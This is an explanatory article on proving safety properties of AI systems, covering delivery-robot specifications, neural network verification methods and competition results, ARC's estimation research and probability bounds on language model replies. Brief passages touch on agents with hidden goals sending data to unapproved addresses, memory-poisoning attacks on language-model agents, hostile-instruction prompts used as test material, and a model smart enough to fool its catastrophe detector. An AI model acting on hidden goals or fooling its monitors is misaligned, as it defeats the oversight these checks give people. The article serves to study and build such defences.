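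Even the overall behaviour can be hard to specify, as with Bollig's pictures of dogs. A colour photograph 200 pixels square is a list of 120,000 numbers. An engineer who wanted to require that the robot brake whenever its camera shows a pedestrian would need a formula that distinguishes the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't. The formula would have to include a child in a raincoat half hidden by a bin and exclude a footballer on a poster.

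The engineer could avoid the formula by writing the specification about the street instead of the photograph, requiring the robot to brake if a person is within two metres. This specification is precise, but it moves the difficulty to the environment model, which must now describe every image the camera might produce when a person is there, including in fog or with mud on the lens.

"Harm" is even harder to define, because people disagree about what it includes. An engineer could define it as pressing on someone's body with a force above 150 newtons. That covers some collisions, but not blocking a fire exit or filming through a bedroom window. A longer list of harms would require a way to compare them. If the robot can avoid bruising a cyclist only by braking so hard that it breaks a box of insulin, somebody has to decide which harm is worse.

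Researchers may eventually find good definitions for some kinds of harm. "Secret" was once a vague word too, and cryptographers were able to define secrecy by what an attacker learns from a message. Harm may be harder to define because it can depend on the circumstances of the people affected, such as who needed the insulin and whether they had any left.

### Properties that need no objective

The kerb proof doesn't refer to deliveries, so it applies equally to a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels, a robot that heads for lamps and a robot with no goals, provided that each follows the braking rule.

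*PerMIT* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind about the stored memory of agents built on language models. An attacker may try to plant material that changes what an agent does later. The theorem shows that, under stated conditions, two runs with different attacker choices produce the same operations and leave the protected part of the memory the same. It holds for any strategy the agent might follow, so the proof requires no knowledge of the language model's goals. However, the machine-checked part covers a single user and excludes the paper's probability bounds and its protocol for sharing memory between users.

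Engineers can write many useful properties for the parcel robot without stating what it is for:

- **A force limit:** for every possible sensor reading x, the force that the program commands is at most 50 newtons.
- **A permitted region:** at every time t, the robot's position lies inside the area S.
- **A limit on added risk:** P(injury if the robot makes the trip) − P(injury if it does not) ≤ 1 in a million.

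A proof of the force limit only has to cover the program's commands. Engineers also need a model of the environment to prove that the robot stays in its region, because slopes and passers-by can move the robot. Proving the limit on added risk requires probabilities for what people in the street will do, a definition of injury, and an assumption about what would happen without the robot.

That last decision can determine whether the robot passes. Suppose the robot injures someone on 1.5 trips in a million, and a van does so on two. The robot fails if it is compared with no delivery, but passes easily if it is compared with the van. The number of trips also matters. A fleet that makes three million trips a year could meet the limit on every trip and still cause three extra injuries a year on average.

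Nobody can yet write "acts in people's interest" in this form. Someone would have to define which people count, what is in their interest and how to combine interests that conflict.

"Has no hidden goal" is also hard to define precisely enough to prove. An engineer might require that a delivery robot reliably bring about no outcome except delivery, but every robot would fail because each delivery also wears down the tyres. The engineer might instead require that the robot's weights contain no objective other than delivery, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a set of weights contains an objective. A practical substitute is to forbid particular actions that a hidden goal might lead to, such as sending data to an unapproved address. A proof that the robot never takes those actions would hold whatever its goals were, but it would protect people only against those actions.

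The Signal project relies on a system whose goals nobody has verified. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) separates a "statistical proposer", such as an AI agent that suggests a proof, from a "deductive verifier" that checks it. The check does not depend on how the agent found the proof. An agent with bad intentions could refuse to produce a proof, but a sound verifier would reject any invalid proof it submitted.

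The agent's goals would matter more if it also wrote the specification and no one reviewed it, because Lean accepts a valid proof even when the theorem is useless. Xataka reports that Chaudhuri does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to a person writing the exam they will take.

This separation works well for proofs and programs because a checker can examine the finished text before anyone relies on it. A robot's actions affect the physical world, so a gatekeeper program that approves or blocks them also needs an accurate model of the environment to predict their effects.

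### Damage within the specification

Suppose the parcel company has a sound proof that its robot always stops before the kerb. A robot reaches a busy crossing and stops 0.05 metres from the edge, in the middle of the ramp that wheelchair users need to get onto the pavement. A woman in a wheelchair is halfway across the road when the lights change. She can't get past the robot, and a car hits her.

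The robot satisfied its specification throughout, since its distance to the kerb never reached zero. A better environment model or a more reliable checker would not have prevented the accident. The robot needed no hidden goal to cause it, and may have been delivering a parcel as the company intended.

The company could add a requirement that the robot never stop on a ramp. A verifier might then find that the program can't meet both requirements, because a robot already on the ramp when traffic appears must either stop there or cross the kerb. The engineers could redesign the program so the robot waits further back until the crossing is clear. They would have found the conflict before another robot reached a crossing, but only because someone thought to write a requirement about ramps.

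## What has been proved about small neural networks?

The kerb proof covered a braking rule that people wrote. If a trained network decides when the robot brakes, the proof has to cover the network's weights instead. The standard question is whether any input in the permitted region produces an output that violates a stated requirement. Such an input is called a counterexample, and a verifier that shows none exists has proved that the network meets the requirement throughout that region.

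Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1.5. We could bound each unit separately. The difference between the inputs lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The rule therefore holds for every permitted input. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both units to output 1 at once, which no input can cause.

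### Bounding a network with straight lines

Bounding each unit separately is the simplest form of bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input, computes a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. This is fast, but the ranges tend to get looser with each layer because they don't record how the units depend on one another.

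A method called CROWN does record this. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one never below the ReLU's output and one never above it. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

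The inputs cancel, which proves the rule without any cases.

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim. Suppose the network subtracts the second unit instead of adding it, so that y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This output always equals x₁ − x₂, so it is true that y never exceeds x₁ − x₂ by more than 0.25. To prove this, the verifier now needs a lower line for the second unit, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1 on the excess. A slope of 0.5 gives the best possible bound, 0.5, which is still too loose to prove the claim.

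The verifier can search for good slopes by making many small adjustments, much as training adjusts weights. This version of the method is called α-CROWN, and several leading verifiers use it. In the example, the verifier can't prove the engineer's claim even with the best slope, so it has to consider cases separately.

### Branch and bound

The usual way to combine bounds with cases is branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A fast, sound method first calculates a guaranteed minimum for the margin by which the network satisfies the rule. If this minimum is positive, the proof is finished. If it is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. It then calculates a minimum for each case and keeps splitting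 until every branch has a positive minimum or it finds a counterexample.

For the engineer's claim, the first margin is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The verifier then splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Each ReLU is exactly linear in each half, so the excess is 0 and the margin is 0.25, which completes the proof.

With n units there may be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, but the verifier can skip most of them. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split, and some combinations never occur. Bollig's second network has three units, which could give eight on–off patterns, but only three occurred in the square of inputs. The verifier can also stop splitting a branch once its bounds are tight enough. Ren and colleagues list search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks that classify small images.

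They also noticed that the margin nearly always improves as a branch gets longer, so their method jumps several splits ahead and then searches for the point where the margin turns positive, instead of calculating the margin after every split. This reduced the average running time by 17–30%.

### Why some networks will stay hard

Such improvements are unlikely to make every network easy to verify. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. Roughly, this means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody has found a fast method that always finds one or shows that none exists. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

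One of those problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula might have many clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. An engineer can turn any such formula into a network whose inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) then outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of these units, one per clause, is the number of failed clauses. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the engineer adds a second total, the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore decide every formula quickly.

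These artificial networks also make good tests because their builder can know the right answer in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set built from 100 formulas, half of which can be true.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular collision-avoidance network is hard to verify. An NP-complete problem can also always be solved given enough time, whereas no program can solve every case of an undecidable problem.

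### Turn advice for aircraft

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its experimental neural version has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

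In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. They wrote ten properties, each covering a range of encounters. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks are good subjects for proof because their inputs are physical quantities rather than photographs.

Researchers now test four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

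So a quarter of the properties were false for these networks. Each counterexample is useful because it is a specific encounter that engineers can examine to judge whether the network is wrong or the property was too strict. The 139 proofs cover every encounter in the stated ranges, but they concern one piece of advice at a time and don't show that two aircraft following the advice won't collide.

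### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP, the source of these results, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and the organisers ranked thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

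| Tool | Problems settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems by combining branch and bound with optimised straight-line bounds on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

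SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that simple methods are fairly good at finding faults, and that the leading tools use most of their sophistication to prove that there are none.

The 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The people who propose the problems choose the networks, the properties and the time limits, and some of them remove problems that are too easy. The winner's results varied a great deal between sets of problems:

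| Problems | Weights in each network | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The networks that generate road images include the largest in this table, but only five of their inputs can vary, each within a small range. The photograph networks are much smaller, but any of their 3,072 inputs can change, which makes many more units uncertain.

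Published figures for the largest network that verifiers can handle are also hard to compare because some count neurons and others count weights. Manino and colleagues say that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. The 68 million in the table is a count of weights, as is the 138 million for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. A layer of 1,000 neurons that takes input from 1,000 others has a million weights, so the two counts can differ by a factor of hundreds. A verifier that can handle a network of a given size may still be unable to prove everything an engineer would like to know about it. Some of the VGGNet16 problems, for example, allow only a single pixel to change.

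### What a proof about a photograph covers

Many of the competition's problems are about robustness. The verifier has to prove that the network will give a photograph the same label even if every brightness value changes by up to a small amount, such as 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This avoids having to define what counts as a dog, but each proof covers only one photograph and its close variations.

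Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though usually with some loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 steps would alter the correct answer. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. A second network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs covering changes of up to 8 steps for 35.5%.

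Engineers could use these figures to compare networks before choosing one, but they couldn't easily use the method to check each image as the parcel robot drives. If the robot's camera takes ten pictures a second, a verifier that needs even ten seconds per picture can't keep up.

### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is unreliable if the verifier has a bug. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The last column of the results table also includes cases where a tool claimed a violation without producing a valid counterexample, so it overstates the number of false proofs. The highest count, 955, was for Agate, a new tool whose developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

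Even so, some tools gave wrong answers, and the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches.

A better safeguard would be for each verifier to output a certificate. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a verifier that does so for every branch. The first example in this section shows how such a certificate works. In the case where x₁ is at least x₂, a counterexample to the rule that y never exceeds 1.5 would have to satisfy three inequalities:

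- x₂ − x₁ ≤ −1.5, because the output breaks the rule
- x₁ ≤ 1, because of the permitted range
- −x₂ ≤ 0, for the same reason

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so there is no counterexample in this case. In general, the certificate lists the number by which to multiply each inequality before adding them, and a checker can do this arithmetic in exact fractions. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

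### Guarantees from random noise

Branch and bound has to analyse a network's individual units, so it generally gets harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs no information about the units. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, has the network label them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. The vote is in effect a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

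Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label appears with probability p, which is more than one half. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change to the photograph smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

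The formula holds because changing the photograph by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by d, which at worst reduces the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. That probability stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

The theorem is exact, but the program has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.23. A sample of 100,000 identical labels would increase it only to about 1.91. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can make the estimate of p, and therefore the radius, too high.

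A radius of 1.23 also allows only a small change when spread evenly over a whole image. In a colour photograph 200 pixels square, with each of its 120,000 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, every number could change by about 0.0036, slightly less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Alternatively, one number could change from 0 to 1 while the rest stayed the same.

Some tools in VNN-COMP make a similar compromise. For example, NNV includes a statistical method that handles larger networks than its exact methods can, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

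### Networks that steer physical systems

When a network steers a robot, engineers want to know where the robot will be after thousands of decisions, so a proof about one output is not enough. A verifier can calculate the range of possible positions after one step, then after two, and so on. But the errors in these ranges accumulate, so in *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) consider the method unsuitable for guarantees without a time limit. The alternative is to find a quantity that satisfies a required condition at every step.

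A proof that the robot settles where it should uses a Lyapunov function as this quantity. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Suppose the target is the middle of the pavement and the robot is x metres away from it. If the network's steering at least halves that distance at every step, the function V = x² falls to a quarter of its value or less each time, and the robot approaches the middle. The verifier has to check only one step, but from every starting position.

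To prove that the robot never enters a dangerous area, engineers use a barrier function. It is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative at the start, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value. If the pavement extends 1 metre on either side of the middle, |x| − 1 could serve as the barrier, where x is the robot's position in metres relative to the middle. The robot might wander, but it would never leave the pavement.

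For complicated systems, developers often train a second network to supply the function and then verify it. VNN-COMP has a set of 12 such problems, in which a learned safety certificate must hold for every state in a bounded region. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The even split is probably because the set includes both initial and fine-tuned certificates. The systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers.

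These proofs still need a model of the environment. In another set of problems, the verifier has to prove that a network keeps a simulated drone stable. The simulation uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, and all the parts together have only 275 weights. Such a proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximation, but doesn't show that it would stabilise a real drone.

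### A network that prescribes antibiotics

Sirman and colleagues combined a proof about a network with a proof about its surroundings. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then outputs a dose.

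They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe ceiling, however many doses the patient receives. Suppose the ceiling is 40 units and each 100 mg adds at most 4 units at its peak. A patient at 30 units can then safely receive up to 250 mg. For any concentration c up to the ceiling, the rule is

dose ≤ 25 × (40 − c).

This is a standard question about a single network, and a verifier called Marabou can answer it. The rest of the argument covers all later doses. The patient's concentration starts below the ceiling, and a dose that obeys the rule can't raise it above that level. If the doses are far enough apart, each one's effect has peaked before the next is given, and can only decrease. The concentration is therefore below the ceiling when the network chooses the next dose, and the same reasoning applies each time.

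Sirman and colleagues wrote this second part in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The condition that the concentration stays at or below the ceiling serves as a barrier function, but they derived it by hand instead of training a network to find it. This division suits both programs, since Marabou can't reason about an unlimited series of doses and Rocq isn't designed to search through a network's cases. However, Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so it would not detect an error in that result.

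The environment model represents the patient's body as a single well-mixed volume that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. If a patient's kidneys start to fail during treatment, the drug leaves the body more slowly, and a dose that obeyed the rule could be too large. The theorem also sets no minimum dose, so a network that never prescribed vancomycin would satisfy it, and the patient might die of the infection.

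### Rounding

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. The most common format in machine learning stores each number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their bounds, like those of other leading tools, are sound only if rounding is ignored.

Manino and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as x increases. But when a program computes it with 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. An engineer could therefore deploy a program that violates a property they had correctly proved of the function.

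This drop is tiny, but rounding errors can build up over many calculations. They also depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* showed that an attacker may be able to exploit these differences.

One way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs written in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools may get better, since most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the test. For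 now, verifying the program works only for much smaller networks than those in VNN-COMP.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge the competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so both tools could count as correct when one proved a property and another reported a violation. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the original conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. A tool whose counterexample has an output that misses those conditions by no more than 0.0001 still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

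A more practical protection against rounding error is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the rule requires. In the first example, the rule allowed outputs up to 1.5, and the proof showed that they never exceed 1. With only two units, the rounding error could not come close to that difference of 0.5. For a large network, engineers would first have to prove how much error rounding can cause on the chip they plan to use.

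## What can be proved about a large language model?

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check one at a time. Verifiers for smaller networks avoid this problem by checking a region of inputs at once, such as every photograph within 2 brightness steps of a given one. Prompts don't form useful regions like this. "Delete the test files" and "Don't delete the test files" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, while a Finnish translation of either has the same meaning and may share no tokens with it.

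Many of the properties people care about also concern a series of actions rather than a single reply. An AI agent might copy a list of passwords into a folder and later upload the folder to a public website. Either step could be harmless on its own, so an engineer can't write a rule against this as a limit on single outputs.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined whether understanding how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, from different random starting weights. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are only about 17 million (64^4) possible inputs, so a computer can run each network on all of them. This brute-force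 proof showed that the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer has a step called attention, which mixes information from the tokens in different shares. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the share that the next number down would get, and the network copies whichever number has the largest share to its output. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the share for 50 is

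1 / (1 + 3/3.44) = 0.53,

so the network should answer 50.

Knowing the network's structure makes a much shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on inputs that mix them. For example, it must be right about 20, 30, 50 and 10 if it is right about every simpler input with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 20, 50, 10 and 30, 30, 50, 10. The proof therefore has to check only the simple inputs. Still shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention depends on a number's size. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies in all, including these:

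| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. The cruder bounds in the last row, for example, let one input number take different values in two parts of the same calculation. The simplest bound on the two-unit network was too loose for the same reason.

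Gross and colleagues measured how much each explanation leaves out by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the proof that checks simple inputs and 8,000 for the one that also uses the explanation of attention. The shorter proofs were therefore the ones with fuller explanations. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

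The remaining errors are a serious problem for larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a total as large as 1. In one case, Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately and had to allow for the worst combination of the errors. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

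*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test for explanations found by other means. An accurate explanation should give a tight bound, and a simple one should give a proof that takes little compute. This is a sensible way to compare explanations, but it doesn't make the method work on large models. Gross and colleagues studied networks with a single layer and only attention, whereas a language model has many layers and other components between them, so there are far more places for errors to compound.

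### Estimating from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones as a possible solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their study, is trying to do this. In the example with 100 small terms, ARC would assume that the signs are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and would estimate a total of about 0.1. This estimate is not a proof, because the signs might all be the same.

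ARC calls the reasons behind such an estimate a heuristic explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes these explanations as models of how the values inside a network are distributed. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a program can calculate this without running the network on any input. The program can do the same for every unit in a layer, approximate the distribution of the next layer's inputs, and continue layer by layer to the output.

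The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this might reveal failures that tests miss. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, so testers would need about 10^18 random inputs to see one. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. But this estimate assumes the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

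The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to read these explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use them to calculate the estimate. Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe happened during training. They would still need a program that recognises a catastrophe from the model's output, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than this program could fool it.

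According to a summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling, but the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reports the team's main result so far, a program that estimates a network's average output over random inputs by tracking how the values of its units vary, separately and together, from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the program was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

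The advantage was greater for rare events. For any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695, an estimate from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing that the probability is zero. With about as much arithmetic as those samples require, the program's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000.

This result is impressive, but it applies to networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. The method was also less successful on deeper networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling when there were eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why the method doesn't carry over to trained networks. The method assumes that the values in each layer roughly follow bell curves and then corrects for the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular complicated departures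 matter much more. ARC proposes to build up a record of the important departures during training but has not yet worked out how.

Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems by generating some and testing it, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works, according to *returning to arc*, an essay by ARC's executive director. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

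### Proofs about a single prompt

Researchers have proved some narrower claims about language models themselves. These claims have to be about probabilities, because a model normally gives every next token a probability above zero. If a program samples tokens from those probabilities without a cutoff, any text could appear. It is therefore usually false that the model will never write a certain sentence, but it may be possible to prove that the sentence is unlikely.

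*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a verifier that calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt obeys a rule. It builds a tree of possible replies by taking the most probable unfinished reply and running the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When a reply is complete, a separate program checks whether it obeys the rule.

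Suppose the rule is that a reply must not reveal anyone's email address. BEAVER has found replies with a total probability of 0.70 that obey the rule and 0.05 that break it, leaving 0.25 unresolved. The probability that a reply obeys the rule is therefore between 0.70 and 0.95. This proves that the prompt is too risky if the developer requires a probability of at least 0.99, but acceptable if the developer requires only 0.65.

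Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on rules about privacy, insecure code and toxic language, using five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did.

Long replies are likely to be harder for BEAVER to check. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each token in its most likely 100-token reply, the whole reply has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. BEAVER would have to examine more than 18,000 replies of that length to account for half of the total probability. It can sometimes prove that a prompt is risky much sooner, when the first few words already break the rule.

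The proof also depends on the program that checks the rule, which can be another neural network trained to recognise toxic language. In that case, BEAVER proves how often that network will approve the reply, which is different from how often the reply is harmless.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches only for harmful replies. It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and uses the difference to decide which branches of the tree to explore. If this difference guides the search poorly, the search is less productive, but the result is still true because the combined probability of the harmful replies it finds can't exceed that of all harmful replies.

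In one test, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, so it could only place their probability between 0 and about 5%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. Some of the other limits were below 10^−20, which is too small to matter in practice. In a revised version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this kind of method can prove a model unsafe but never safe. Nazeri and colleagues report upper limits, but these are statistical estimates from samples.

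### Estimates over many prompts

A proof about one prompt does not cover a reworded version of it. If a prompt has 20 words and each could be any of five synonyms, there are 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. Wadhwa and colleagues report that existing certificates for small wording changes rely on sampling or on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. They describe these certificates as statistical guarantees rather than proved limits.

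Certificates that cover many different prompts are also statistical. In an example from *Lumos* (2025), a model must reply safely with a probability of at least 0.99 when prompts are drawn from a stated distribution of attempts to elicit harm. As with the parcel robot's trial deliveries, a tester can estimate this probability from a random sample, but the estimate does little to predict whether an attacker who keeps searching will find a prompt that works.

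BEAVER can be part of such an estimate. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts that surrounded a request with hostile instructions, and used BEAVER to prove which were risky. For every model and every rule, they then estimated with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

### A robot with one verified component

Developers can also design a system so that a proof about a small part is useful. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, June 2026) describes robots controlled by two networks. A large network, built from pretrained models, interprets pictures and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, uses this list and readings from safety sensors to choose the robot's action.

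The verifier checks only the small network, which must satisfy the safety rules for every list the large network could send. For example, if the sensors show an obstacle close in front, the small network must not select forward movement, even if the large network has misidentified the obstacle as an open door.

In three simulated settings, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs. The certificate is probabilistic, with a target of 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is wrong. For inputs outside that region, another program checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This sometimes made the simulated robot less useful, and in one version its success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

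A real robot had no collisions in 18 trips with the extra program and five in 18 without it. This suggests that the program helps a great deal, although 18 trips without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

The proof doesn't show that the large network interprets its instructions correctly, so the robot could travel safely to the wrong room. The rules can also cover only what the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet cover a rule such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table, because the robot would have to recognise the glass.

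### Which claims about frontier models have a proof?

For the most capable current models, often called frontier models, the position is as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For this prompt, the chance of a reply that breaks a checkable rule is between 5% and 30% | A developer with the weights could prove this, at least for short replies; BEAVER's tests used models with up to 70 billion weights |
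| The model replies safely to at least 99% of prompts from a stated distribution | Statistical estimate only |
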